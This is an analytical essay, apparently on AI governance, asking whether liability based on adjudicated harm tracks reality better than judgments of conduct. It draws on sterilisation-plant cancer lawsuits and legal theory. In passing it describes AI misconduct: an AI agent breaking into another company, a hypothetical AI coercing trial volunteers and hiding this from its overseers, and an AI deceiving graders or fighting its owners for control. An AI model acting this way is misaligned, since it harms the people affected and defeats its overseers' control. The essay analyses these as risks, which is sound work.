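# Whether adjudicated harm is closer to reality than evaluators' judgments of conduct

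## How an injury becomes a penalty, and why this matters for AI

Adjudicated harm is the harm that a court, jury, arbitrator or claims assessor finds, which may differ from the harm that happened. The distinction has become important in AI safety because people disagree about how to control powerful AI systems. The usual methods rely on judgments of conduct, in which an evaluator, such as a human rater during training or an inspector later on, decides whether an action was acceptable, regardless of its consequences. Some people would rather rely on outcome-based sanctions, which are penalties set by the resulting harm and not by how the system behaved. One example is the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal to make AI developers liable for the damage their systems do. People have to judge harm as well, and it is not obvious that they judge it more accurately than conduct, even though harm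 seems more objective.

Suppose an AI agent runs a plant that sterilises medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. The agent schedules the batches and decides when to vent the gas. Over the years, several people living nearby develop cancer, and one sues.

The first half of this story is close to happening. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announces a product for running control rooms autonomously, for the petrochemicals company Borouge International. Xinhua's *China's chemical engineering large language model upgraded with task execution ability* (2026) describes agents that plan tasks, call up tools and check the results, though the model works alongside professionals and does not replace them. The second half has already happened in Willowbrook, Illinois, and Covington, Georgia, at plants run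 by humans.

### From illness to payment

A plant pays nothing for an injury unless someone notices it and traces it back to the plant. In Willowbrook, a regulator noticed the danger. Insurance Journal's *Jury Awards Illinois Woman $363 Million in Suit Over Plant’s Toxic Gas* (2022) dates the lawsuits against the operator, Sterigenics, from 2018, when the US Environmental Protection Agency published research showing that residents faced some of the country's highest cancer risks from toxic air pollution. The plant had opened in 1984. The Covington plant had emitted the gas since 1967, but the public became alarmed only in 2019, according to Manins (2026) in *Georgia man’s $70M verdict may be slashed in landmark toxic gas case*. Digital harms can surface faster, but the party responsible may still be slow to realise that it caused them. When an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging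 Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, writes Porcaro (2026) in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*.

Next, a court has to find that harm occurred. Cancer is among the easiest harms to establish, because a doctor has usually diagnosed it before any lawyer is involved. But legislators decide which harms count. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a new product liability law, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to some kinds of property and data, but does not list a raised risk of cancer. If the plant made ten thousand neighbours slightly more likely to fall ill, it would presumably owe nothing under this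 law until some of them did.

Establishing the cause comes next and is harder. General causation is whether ethylene oxide can cause this kind of cancer at all, and specific causation is whether it caused this particular case. The Environmental Protection Agency classes the gas as carcinogenic, which largely answers the general question but not the specific one. In September 2022 an Illinois jury found that Sterigenics had caused Willowbrook resident Sue Kamuda's cancer. Two months later a different jury in the same county heard Teresa Fornek's claim about the same gas from the same plant and decided that the company was not to blame, according to CBS News' *Jury clears Sterigenics in second trial over toxic emissions*. Both juries could be right, because a gas can cause one neighbour's cancer and not another's. No later event will show whether either jury was wrong.

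If the claimant wins, the jury or judge sets the damages, the sum that the injurer must pay. Compensatory damages are meant to make up for the loss, and punitive damages are meant to punish. Kamuda's lawyers asked for $21 million in compensatory damages and $325 million in punitive damages, the National Law Review reports. The jurors awarded the $325 million requested to punish the companies, but set compensation at $38 million, nearly double the request. This counts slightly against the expectation that harm is easier to measure than the punishment deserved.

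The Covington case shows how much of a large award can depend on conduct. The jury gave Gary Walker, a retired truck driver with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, $20 million in compensation and $50 million in punitive damages. Georgia caps punitive damages in such cases at $250,000 unless the jury finds an intent to harm. Eleven of the twelve jurors found such intent. In November 2026, Manins reports, an appeals court kept the verdict but let a new jury decide whether there was intent, so the total may still fall to $20.25 million. Almost $50 million therefore depends on a judgment of conduct, namely what the companies knew and allowed, and only the compensation is strictly an outcome-based sanction.

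Finally, the defendant pays or settles. After losing to Kamuda and beating Fornek, Sterigenics agreed to pay $408 million to as many as 870 people, an average of about $470,000 each. Insurance Journal (2023) quotes its parent company's statement that the settlement was not an admission of liability, or that the emissions had ever posed a safety hazard. For nearly all of these people, no court had made any findings, and the amount was negotiated based on what courts might have found.

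This last step is harder when an AI agent is in charge of the plant, because the agent has no money. The company that owns or built it pays, and then has to respond to the loss by changing the agent, for example by retraining it or restricting what it can do. Some agents may have no company behind them. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that liability covers firms such as OpenAI but not agents without an owner.

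### Strict liability and negligence

Accident law's two basic rules require different sets of these decisions. Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they caused, however careful they were. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many jurisdictions is liable if the animal hurts anyone. Under negligence, people must pay for harm they caused only if they took less than reasonable care. Under either rule, somebody must notice the illness, and a court must find the harm and its cause and put a sum on it. Negligence also requires a finding that the injurer's care fell short, so a negligence verdict contains a judgment of conduct as well as a finding of harm.

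*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives a simple model of this. Let *x* be what the injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm if it happens. The best level of care minimises total expected cost, *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability the injurer pays *x* and, when an accident happens, *h*. The injurer's costs are then the same as society's, so a self-interested injurer picks the best level of care without the court having to calculate it. Under negligence the court calculates the best level and makes injurers who fall below it pay *h* when an accident happens. Meeting the standard costs injurers less than missing it, so they meet it.

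Both rules lead to the same level of care, but a court applying negligence must calculate the best level, observe the actual level, and observe the harm. Under strict liability, Shavell writes, it need only observe the harm. Strict liability also encourages precautions that a negligence standard cannot include because a court cannot observe them. For example, a strictly liable driver has a reason to check the mirror even though a court cannot tell how often he does. This makes strict liability appealing for AI, where much of what matters happens inside the system.

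In the model, however, observing the harm is a single step, and damages equal *h* by assumption. In Willowbrook, it took a federal study, and then juries had to decide what caused the harm and how much to award.

The assumption that the operator pays for all the harm matters, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a $1 million filter would cut the chance of a $50 million harm at the plant from 5% to 1%. The expected harm is $2.5 million without the filter. With it, the filter and the remaining expected harm come to $1.5 million, so an operator who pays for all the harm buys the filter. Now suppose that illnesses go unnoticed, or claims fail on causation, so often that the operator pays in only one case out of four. The operator's expected bill is then $625,000 without the filter and $1.125 million with it, so the operator does not buy it. A negligence rule would not help, because a careless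 operator whom nobody connects with the illness does not pay under that rule either. An inspector could help by ordering the filter before anyone falls ill.

In practice, courts mostly apply negligence and keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Porcaro would put advanced AI in that class, and Kahn finds the idea gaining support in the autumn of 2026. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want AI firms to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while the centre-right considers the existing AI Act sufficient.

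The product liability directive that does apply falls between the two rules. A claimant need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", or that the law requires. Deciding what people are entitled to expect takes an evaluator's judgment, though of a product rather than a person. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. This helps the neighbours of our plant, but it also means that a finding of cause may rest on the manufacturer's failure to rebut the presumption.

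### Why a wrong value goes uncorrected

The case for tying a penalty to facts comes from an argument about how AI systems learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the AI safety institute MIRI, made it in 2022 as item 21 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a list of reasons to expect that very capable AI will be fatal. Developers train a model by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a measured error. A false belief leads the model to make bad predictions, which increase the error, and the next adjustment pushes the belief towards the truth. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back". Training also corrects faulty ways of forming beliefs, and because there is only one world to be right about, all these corrections push the model in roughly the same direction.

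Values are different, because a utility function, meaning the ranking of outcomes that an agent acts on, can take endlessly many forms, many of them stable and consistent. If the agent at the plant wrongly believes a valve is shut, it will predict the wrong pressure, and the gauge will show the error. But if it is right about every valve and cares only about output, not about the neighbours, its predictions will be as good as anyone's and no gauge will reveal the problem. Training won't reveal it either if the agent also behaves well in every situation its trainers thought to test.

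Yudkowsky uses human evolution as his example. Natural selection shaped our ancestors strictly for reproduction, yet humans became able to land on the Moon, while their goals drifted away from reproduction. He concludes that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, meaning its tendency to want what its makers intended.

If half the training examples reward decent behaviour, training can penalise indecent habits as surely as false beliefs, at least in the situations the examples cover. But people have to write and grade the examples, and an agent with the wrong goal can pass them all by working out what the graders want. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute over whether AI capabilities will outrun alignment, discusses where grading can be done without people. A chess program can learn from a simulator that recognises checkmate, and a mathematical one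 from software that checks proofs. According to the review, neither moral philosophy nor law has such an outside check.

Outcome-based sanctions still depend on human judgment, although they appear to close this gap. A rater who reads the agent's account of why it vented the gas sees what the agent chose to write, whereas a lymphoma does not depend on how well the agent writes. If illness reliably led to a penalty for the agent, indifference to the neighbours would start to produce losses, as a false belief about a valve does, and nobody would need to look inside the agent or approve of its reasons. But the illness harms the neighbours, and it affects the agent only through the decisions of regulators, doctors, juries and the company that pays. Law is on the list of fields without an outside judge. Yudkowsky argues elsewhere in the list that human operators err systematically and that an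 AI can deceive them, and he would probably say the same of juries.

Even a perfectly accurate penalty might change only an agent's behaviour, not its goals. According to items 16 and 17 of the same list, training a system on an exact target does not make it adopt that target as its own goal, and good behaviour can come from a system that is deceiving its overseers. An agent that stops venting gas because lawsuits are expensive may vent it again once it expects no lawsuit. Still, the neighbours are much better off while the lawsuits continue than they would be without them.

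### Three tests of "closer to reality"

To say that findings of harm are closer to reality than judgments of conduct could mean several things, and the evidence differs for each.

Being closer to reality could mean that independent judges agree more often. Researchers commonly report agreement as kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The two Willowbrook juries are a poor test because they heard about different women. A good test gives separate assessors the same file and asks some of them whether the treatment or the plant caused the injury and others whether anyone was careless. Low agreement counts strongly against the judgments, because assessors who contradict each other cannot all be right. High agreement proves less, because every juror in Illinois could share the same mistake about ethylene oxide.

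"Closer to reality" could also mean that the finding matches the fact. It then matters whether the errors are noise, which averages out over many cases, or bias, which runs in one direction. If a court awards one neighbour too much and the next too little, the plant's total bill may still come out about right. But if the court regularly misses slow cancers, whoever causes them pays too little. Testing for this is hard because it requires some evidence of the truth that doesn't come through the court. For conduct, it is also not always clear what the truth would be. In Shavell's model, the right level of care can in principle be calculated, but real jurors asked about "reasonable" care are partly applying a convention.

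The last meaning concerns how hard it is for the judged party to change the finding without changing the fact, and for capable AI it is probably the most important. Any attempt to do this is influence, whether lawful, like hiring a persuasive expert, or unlawful, like altering a record. The difficulty of influence should be compared with the difficulty of avoiding the harm. If the filter costs $1 million and raising enough doubt about causation to defeat the claims costs $300,000, a penalty for harm mostly rewards producing doubt. Even under a rule that was accurate for decades against ordinary companies, an agent that argues better than the experts or keeps the emissions log itself could find it easier to change the finding than to avoid the harm. Judgments of conduct face the same problem, since the inspector reads that log too.

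## The case for penalising harm

The main argument for penalising harm is that a court needs less information to do it. Whether it penalises harm or negligence, the court must establish the harm, its cause and its amount. To penalise negligence, it must also decide how careful the injurer should have been, which takes a surprising amount of information.

### What a court has to work out

The Berkman Klein Center's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law* traces the best-known test of careless conduct to a 1947 case about sunken barges. A tug had removed one of the lines tying the barges to a Manhattan pier. The remaining lines broke, and the barges drifted downriver and sank. Nobody was aboard, though an attendant could have saved them. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept an attendant aboard. He reasoned that leaving out a precaution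 is careless if *B < PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss if it happens. Lawyers now call this the Hand formula. Hand put no numbers in it, but considered the strong wind, the busy harbour and the valuable cargo, and concluded that the owner was at fault.

Using the formula with numbers takes far more information. Suppose a sudden gas leak at the sterilisation plant would do $1,000,000 of harm. Without special care, the chance of a leak is 10% a year. Better valves cost $20,000 a year and reduce the chance to 5%. Better valves plus a night technician cost $60,000 a year and reduce it to 4%. These numbers are invented, but *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) uses a similar table.

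| Care | Cost of care | Chance of a leak | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Valves | $20,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Valves and technician | $60,000 | 4% | $40,000 | $100,000 |

The valves alone give the lowest total. To hold the plant to that standard, a court needs every number in the table and must also know what the plant did. Adding the technician to the valves costs $40,000 and prevents only $10,000 of expected harm. A court that misread the formula could still require both, because together they cost $60,000, which is less than the $100,000 of expected harm. The Berkman Klein Center also warns courts against comparing a precaution's cost with the loss that happened and forgetting how unlikely that loss was, as a court might if it weighed the $60,000 against a $1,000,000 leak.

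The plant will act on the court's mistakes. If the court requires the technician, the plant hires one, because $60,000 is less than the $70,000 it would expect to pay for the valves plus liability for falling short. That wastes $30,000 a year. If the court requires nothing, the plant takes no precautions, and the neighbours bear $100,000 a year of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the last column shows the plant's own costs, so the plant buys the valves and nothing more. The court doesn't need the numbers in the table. It only has to make the plant pay $1,000,000 when a leak does that much harm. The plant does need the numbers, but it can usually learn them more easily than a judge can.

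In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told Filan that the key advantage of liability for AI is that the government doesn't need to know which steps make a system safe. He doubts that the leading laboratories know either, but they have most of the expertise, and he wants it to be their job to find out.

Rizzo took the argument further in *Law Amid Flux*, a 1980 article that *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises. He held that courts cannot do the calculation at all, because technology keeps changing, nobody can say clearly what an injurer should have foreseen, and social cost has no objective measure. He wanted courts to stop pursuing efficiency and instead decide who caused the harm, using common-sense ideas of causation. With fewer issues in dispute, the two sides would more often agree on the likely outcome and settle.

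His point about technology applies well to AI, where a precaution that was advanced in January may be obsolete by December. His doubts about measuring social cost give weaker support for penalising harm, because they apply to damages too. If a court cannot value the neighbours' suffering when it decides how much care was reasonable, it cannot value that suffering when it sets the damages the plant must pay. Common sense is also less useful for deciding who caused a lymphoma than for deciding who caused a collision.

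### Precautions and choices that courts miss

A negligence standard misses other precautions besides the driver's mirror. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. If the firm has to pay for any crane accident, it may buy a safer crane. Under negligence, it may keep the old one, knowing that a claimant would struggle to prove that a new crane was clearly needed.

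An AI developer makes many choices of this kind, such as how long to keep testing a model that has passed every test so far. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that negligence would push developers to adopt only well-established safety practices, and no established practice makes a highly capable system reliably safe. A strictly liable developer has a reason to look for better practices, or to wait six months until someone finds them.

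Strict liability also affects how much of a dangerous activity people engage in. Even with the valves, our plant causes its neighbours $50,000 a year in expected harm. If it earns $40,000 a year after paying for the valves, society would be better off without it. Under negligence, the owner keeps it running because he has taken due care and owes nothing. He would close it under strict liability, since he would expect to lose $10,000 a year. In principle a court could find the owner negligent for running the plant at all, but the Berkman Klein Center notes that courts rarely consider this, largely because they cannot work out the right amount of any activity.

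All of this assumes that victims can do little to protect themselves. If they can do more, full compensation may make them careless. The Berkman Klein Center imagines a farmer who lets his animals wander near the tracks because the railway will pay for any that its trains hit. The usual remedy is to deny or reduce compensation when the victim was careless, which lawyers call a defence of contributory negligence. The court then has to decide how careful the victim should have been. Shavell points out that the answer generally depends on what the injurer could have done and at what cost, so the court still has to work out the table and avoids little more than having to observe the care that the injurer actually took.

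The neighbours of a gas plant can't do much about a leak, but a business that gives an AI agent its bank login and lets it run overnight has more control over its own risk. The informational case for strict liability is therefore stronger when AI harms outsiders than when it harms its users.

### When to price harm and when to punish conduct

In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) proposed a rule for choosing between charging for harm and punishing conduct. He defines a price as what people pay for doing something the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what it forbids. Strict liability works like a price and negligence more like a sanction. If officials can measure the harm accurately but don't know what the right conduct would be, they should set a price. If they know the right conduct but are likely to misjudge the harm, they should set a standard and punish people who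 fall short of it. The size of the punishment then matters less, as long as it is large enough that people prefer to comply.

By this rule, the sudden leak is a good candidate for a price, because everyone knows when it happened and where the gas came from, and a judge would find the engineering choices hard to assess. The slow cancers are a better candidate for a standard, because courts will miss many of them and an inspector can measure the gas.

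Weil makes a similar distinction between AI and climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car, so he favours taxing emissions. With AI, he expects that a system's risk will be hard to estimate beforehand, but that people will often be able to tell which system harmed them. That seems right for a hacked company or a drained bank account, but less so for a person who made a bad medical decision after months of talking to several chatbots. In that case, both the harm and the right conduct are hard to establish, so Cooter's rule does not settle what to do.

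### Victims have a reason to speak up

Injured people often know that something has gone wrong, and the prospect of compensation gives them a reason to report it, keep the evidence and look for the cause. Hugging Face, for example, went to the FBI without waiting for OpenAI. Inspectors, by contrast, have to go looking for bad conduct. Shavell uses this difference to separate private law, where the parties themselves bring suits, from public enforcement, where the state pays police, safety inspectors and tax auditors to detect violations. Human raters usually lose nothing if they overlook a bad action during AI training.

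The incentive to take precautions depends on whether victims find it worth suing. A company that expects few claims will skip precautions, as the plant did with its $1 million filter. The Berkman Klein Center considers this a drawback of negligence rules, because having to prove carelessness makes suing more expensive and discourages some victims. Strict liability would bring more victims to court, though hardly anyone would sue alone over a $10 loss under any rule.

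Victims also have a reason to blame a rich company for illnesses it did not cause. A court can use their reports to decide what to investigate, but it still has to check them.

### Proposals for AI developers

Weil starts from an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A developer gains from releasing a powerful model, but strangers bear much of the risk. He would make developers strictly liable for the harm, require them to carry insurance, and add punitive damages for risks too large to insure. He was still presenting all three in February 2026, at an event described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

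The punitive damages are meant to cover harms too large to compensate afterwards. A company that kills a million people would go bankrupt before it had paid for them all, and after a bad enough disaster there may be no courts left to sue in. Weil would therefore collect the money earlier, from companies whose systems cause a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, cannot find enough volunteers honestly, and tricks or coerces people into taking part while hiding this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 of them, at $100,000 each, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

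Only $10 million of this $2.01 billion bill, about 0.5%, is for harm that happened. The rest depends on *P* and *L* for an accident that never took place. The jury can leave out *B*, the cost of precautions, but it must estimate the other two terms of the Hand formula for an event without precedent. If it put the chance at 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks, and earlier, before anyone has seen the system fail. That may be a good answer to supporters of regulation, but in giving it Weil concedes that for the largest risks a court can no longer simply observe the harm.

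The law would also have to change. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is a judgment of conduct, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. Weil wants courts or legislatures to relax both limits. Even then, the plan works only if smaller disasters come before the largest ones, and he accepts that they may not.

Developers of models with more dangerous capabilities would need more insurance. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or enough capital to cover itself, could not deploy. The requirement is meant for developers who sincerely but wrongly believe their systems are harmless, because an insurer that makes the same mistake loses money. But the insurer has to set its premium before any harm occurs, probably from safety tests and the developer's practices. It would therefore still be judging conduct,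 though with a financial reason to judge correctly. Coverage is also limited to around $10 billion per policy, according to what Weil told Filan, who calculated that this would pay for about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use.

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed something similar in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson expects many near misses for every such catastrophe, so penalties for near misses should make developers careful about the real thing. He would use strict liability because nobody can say what proper care would be, and require insurance. Damages would follow a formula:

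*D = (M + H) × F^N*

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* (above 0) and *F* (above 1) are numbers the lawmaker picks, and *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had owners who monitored it negligently, changed greatly in its values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole property from others.

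In Weil's clinical trial, *H* is $10 million. If *M* is $1 million, *F* is 3, and the jury finds that the system was an agent and deceived people, *N* is 2 and the damages are $99 million. If the jury also finds that the system had a wide scope of tasks, they rise to $297 million. Weil says Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but one disputable item triples the damages. Weil also objects that many of the conditions are matters of degree and that there is no good reason to weight them equally. The formula's reliance on conduct matters more to whether harm is the better anchor. Hanson multiplies a finding of harm by judgments of conduct, which include negligent monitoring and two findings about how the AI behaved, deception and fighting for control. Yudkowsky, who thinks little of most safety plans, said he could see the regime helping if governments enforced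 it worldwide.

A more recent model bill, in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), comes closer to basing liability on harm alone. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable once a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Claimants would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and could sue as a group. The bill avoids Weil's speculative arithmetic, but it would not cover a near miss that injures a hundred people. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would also be liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" harm from later versions, which brings back one of the questions Rizzo hoped strict liability would remove.

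### Defective products

Existing product liability law might seem to show that courts cannot apply strict liability without judging conduct. Under the European directive, a claimant must prove that the product was defective. Henderson (2002), in *Why Negligence Dominates Tort*, argues that American product liability is truly strict only for manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its maker's own design. A court can compare a cracked bottle with the one the company meant to make. When the complaint is about the design or the warnings, courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have done better, which is a negligence test even if it is called strict liability.

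Most complaints about AI would be of the second kind. Copies of a model are normally identical, so a model that deceives trial volunteers is unlikely to be one bad copy. It is also unclear whether American product liability applies to AI. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

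This is a fair description of the law, but Weil and the Future of Life Institute propose to change it. They would treat the development of advanced AI like blasting, where liability doesn't depend on whether the dynamite was defective. Even Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence, would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear enough malfunction, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. If a chatbot urged a child to commit suicide, that fact would be enough for the parents to bring the case before a jury, provided they could also show injury and causation. Negligence in such cases would depend mostly on what happened.

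American courts may still resist the comparison with blasting. They generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and Shavell shows that they define "common" broadly. Even supplying gas can count as common when a single company does it, if its pipes run everywhere in town. AI could count as common too, because more than a billion people use it, although only a few companies develop the most powerful models. Shavell considers it a mistake to require that the activity be uncommon and has found no other country that does so.

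### Why negligence dominates

Henderson's more serious objection is that strict liability for everything a business causes could not work even if it were desirable. He imagines a man who eats pasta, drinks two beers and goes to his basement to use a lathe. The light fails, he steps on a roller skate, and the lathe injures his hand. The accident would not have happened without the pasta, the beer, the skate, the lathe, the builder or the electrician. Today a court would ask which of the businesses involved was careless or sold something defective, and would probably find that none was liable. Without that question, Henderson says, the court would have no rational way to choose among them.

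The claim that strict liability leaves a court with less to do is weaker when a harm has many causes. Shavell's basic model has one injurer and an obvious cause. In Henderson's basement example, the court relies on fault to pick one cause out of many, so removing fault makes causation harder to decide.

His other argument concerns insurance. A strictly liable company in effect insures everyone it might injure. Insurers go out of business if the riskiest customers pay the same as everyone else, or if customers become reckless once they have cover. A company that sells lathes charges careful and careless buyers the same price, and it can't control how they use the lathes at home. Careful buyers would be better off with their own insurance policies, because the price of the lathe would make them pay for everyone else's injuries.

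Henderson accepts strict liability where its limits are clear, the company controls the danger and the victims are passive. Blasting and compensation for injuries at work both qualify. Courts can then settle causation by asking whether the harm was the sort that makes the activity dangerous. He cites a case in which vibrations from distant blasting led mink on a farm to kill their young. The court found that this was not one of the dangers that make blasting hazardous, so the blaster did not have to pay.

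The gas plant would probably meet these conditions. For AI, the Future of Life Institute's bill draws a fairly clear boundary by covering only general-purpose models capable of catastrophe and trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. But a general-purpose model can contribute to almost any accident, as the beer and the pasta did. If the man in the basement had asked a chatbot how to wire the light, its developer would be a defendant too. Henderson's objection would therefore apply to a rule that imposed liability for every loss to which AI contributes. A narrower rule, for harm that an AI agent does to outsiders while its developer controls it, would fit his conditions much better and still cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

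## The case that a finding of harm is another human verdict

Even under the narrowest strict liability rule, people must decide whether a harm happened, what caused it and how to value it. Lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers have given reasons to doubt that these decisions match the facts any better than judgments of conduct do.

The company that runs the sterilisation plant suffers the consequences of a false belief about a valve without anyone having to intervene, but it suffers consequences for harming the neighbours only if an institution makes it pay. The company therefore learns from what that institution concludes. A company that wins a case it should have lost learns the same lesson as one that harmed nobody.

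### How a judge finds a fact

In *Say It with Music* (1948), the American judge Jerome Frank attacked the idea that trial courts discover facts. On the conventional theory, which he wrote as *R × F = D*, a judge applies a legal rule *R* to the facts *F* to reach a decision *D*, so anyone who knows the rule and the facts can check the decision.

Frank objected that the judge never has *F*. The events happened in the past and outside the courtroom, so the judge has to work like a historian, from what witnesses say. A witness may have misperceived the event, may misremember it, or may misreport it, honestly or not. The judge may also misread the witnesses. Frank therefore replaced *F* with *SF*, the judge's subjective version of the facts, making the formula *R × SF = D*.

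He imagined a Mr Angry who sues a Mr Brash for hitting him in the eye. One witness saw the punch, and two others swear that they spent the whole day with Brash and saw no such thing. The trial judge may believe either story, and an appeals court will accept the choice because it did not see the witnesses testify.

As a young lawyer, Frank took part in a week-long trial in which the judge ruled against his side on every doubtful point of evidence, then decided the case in his client's favour. A year later the judge explained that he had thought the client a hard-working woman who shouldn't lose her property to a rich plaintiff, but had believed the law was on the plaintiff's side. So he found the facts in her favour, knowing no higher court would disturb them, and gave the plaintiff the procedural rulings so that there would be nothing to appeal. Frank doubted that many judges do this deliberately.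 He thought most who bend the facts are at best half aware of it.

He made clear that his argument covers only cases that depend on conflicting testimony. If an X-ray showed that Angry had a broken cheekbone, the judge could hardly find him unhurt, but could still be wrong about who hit him. The Willowbrook jurors didn't have to trust anyone's memory to know that Sue Kamuda had cancer. Frank's point also applies to judgments of conduct, perhaps more strongly, because what a manager knew about a leak, and when, often has to be established by testimony.

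### Verdicts that the public can accept

Frank assumed that courts try to find the truth and often fail. In *Agent Orange Meets the Blue Bus*, the law professor Charles Nesson (1986) restated his thesis from a year earlier that courts also have another aim. In his best-known puzzle, a driver at night swerves to avoid a bus coming down the middle of the road and hits a tree. He cannot tell whose bus it was, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on that road. A claimant in a civil case normally has to show only that his story is more likely than not, so 80% should be enough, yet many people feel that he should lose.

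If a hundred such drivers sued, a court would be wrong about 80 times if it rejected every claim and about 20 times if it upheld them all. In *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, Shaviro describes a legal rule that denies recovery anyway, and thinks the intuition behind it has wide appeal. Nesson's explanation is that people want a verdict to be an account of what happened, and "80% of the buses are blue" doesn't describe any event that night. He considers an outcome legally probable if it "best accomplishes a just and acceptable resolution of the dispute". Very high odds, perhaps 95%, may be acceptable on their own.

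Nesson applied this to the case of John Lilley, who had emptied drums of the defoliant Agent Orange into aircraft tanks in Vietnam. Lilley developed lymphatic cancer and died of leukaemia in 1976. A medical expert concluded from his records, his exposure and the scientific literature that dioxin, a contaminant in the defoliant, had caused the cancer. Judge Weinstein dismissed the case before a jury could hear it, because no acceptable study of veterans had shown that Agent Orange caused such illnesses. Thousands of other veterans had joined a class action and settled for $180 million. Weinstein thought that their evidence was no better than Lilley's, and that their claims would also have been dismissed if they had not settled.

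Nesson thought a jury should have heard Lilley's case. He argues that the public would have accepted a verdict in Lilley's favour because dioxin could believably have caused the cancer and because the defendants had wrongly exposed him to it. If he is right about the second reason, jurors who think badly of a company will more readily find that it caused a harm, and an agent that appears careful may escape findings of harm as well as findings of carelessness. One lawsuit and a puzzle about buses undermine the assumption that a court can settle causation before it forms an opinion of the defendant, though they can't show how often that opinion affects the finding.

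### Harms that nobody reports

Most injuries never get as far as a judge. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divide the route to court into three steps. People realise that an experience has injured them (naming), hold someone else responsible (blaming), and ask that person or company for a remedy (claiming). Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation once took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when they came to see this as a problem.

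People can fail at any of these steps, and the party responsible can make that more likely. Felstiner and colleagues imagine a population downwind of a nuclear test site, in which some people unknowingly have cancer and those responsible for the radiation may be manipulating the information. People can also fail at the blaming step, because those who blame themselves for a misfortune are less likely to complain about it. Someone who gives up a good job on a chatbot's advice may well blame herself, and may then ask the same chatbot whether she has a claim.

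The number of known harms can also rise without any new injury. After a woman described on Chicago television how she had won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop, hundreds of women called the station with similar stories. A regulator counting complaints a week earlier would have missed nearly all of them. In *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, Hammerslev and colleagues analysed 572 articles that use or cite the three-step framework. They also found many mechanisms that sort problems before any dispute begins.

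Felstiner and colleagues call disputes "social constructs", but their own examples suggest that harm is more than a matter of opinion. They suppose, for example, that radiation gives cancer to 30% of a population and that only a third of those people know they are ill, which makes sense only if the other two thirds have cancer too. They concede that somebody has to choose a definition of injury, but they think people mostly agree on what counts. Their work is better evidence that courts see a biased selection of harms than that people invent harms. Courts see too few harms, and which ones they see depends partly on the victims' education, class and connections. An inspector who measures the gas at the fence doesn't depend on victims coming forward.

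### Worse off than what?

Philosophers raise a different worry, which would remain even if every victim sued and every witness told the truth. On the most widely held theory of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone overall if it makes things go worse for that person, on the whole, than they would otherwise have gone (Hanna 2015, *Harm*). How things would otherwise have gone cannot be observed, because it never happened.

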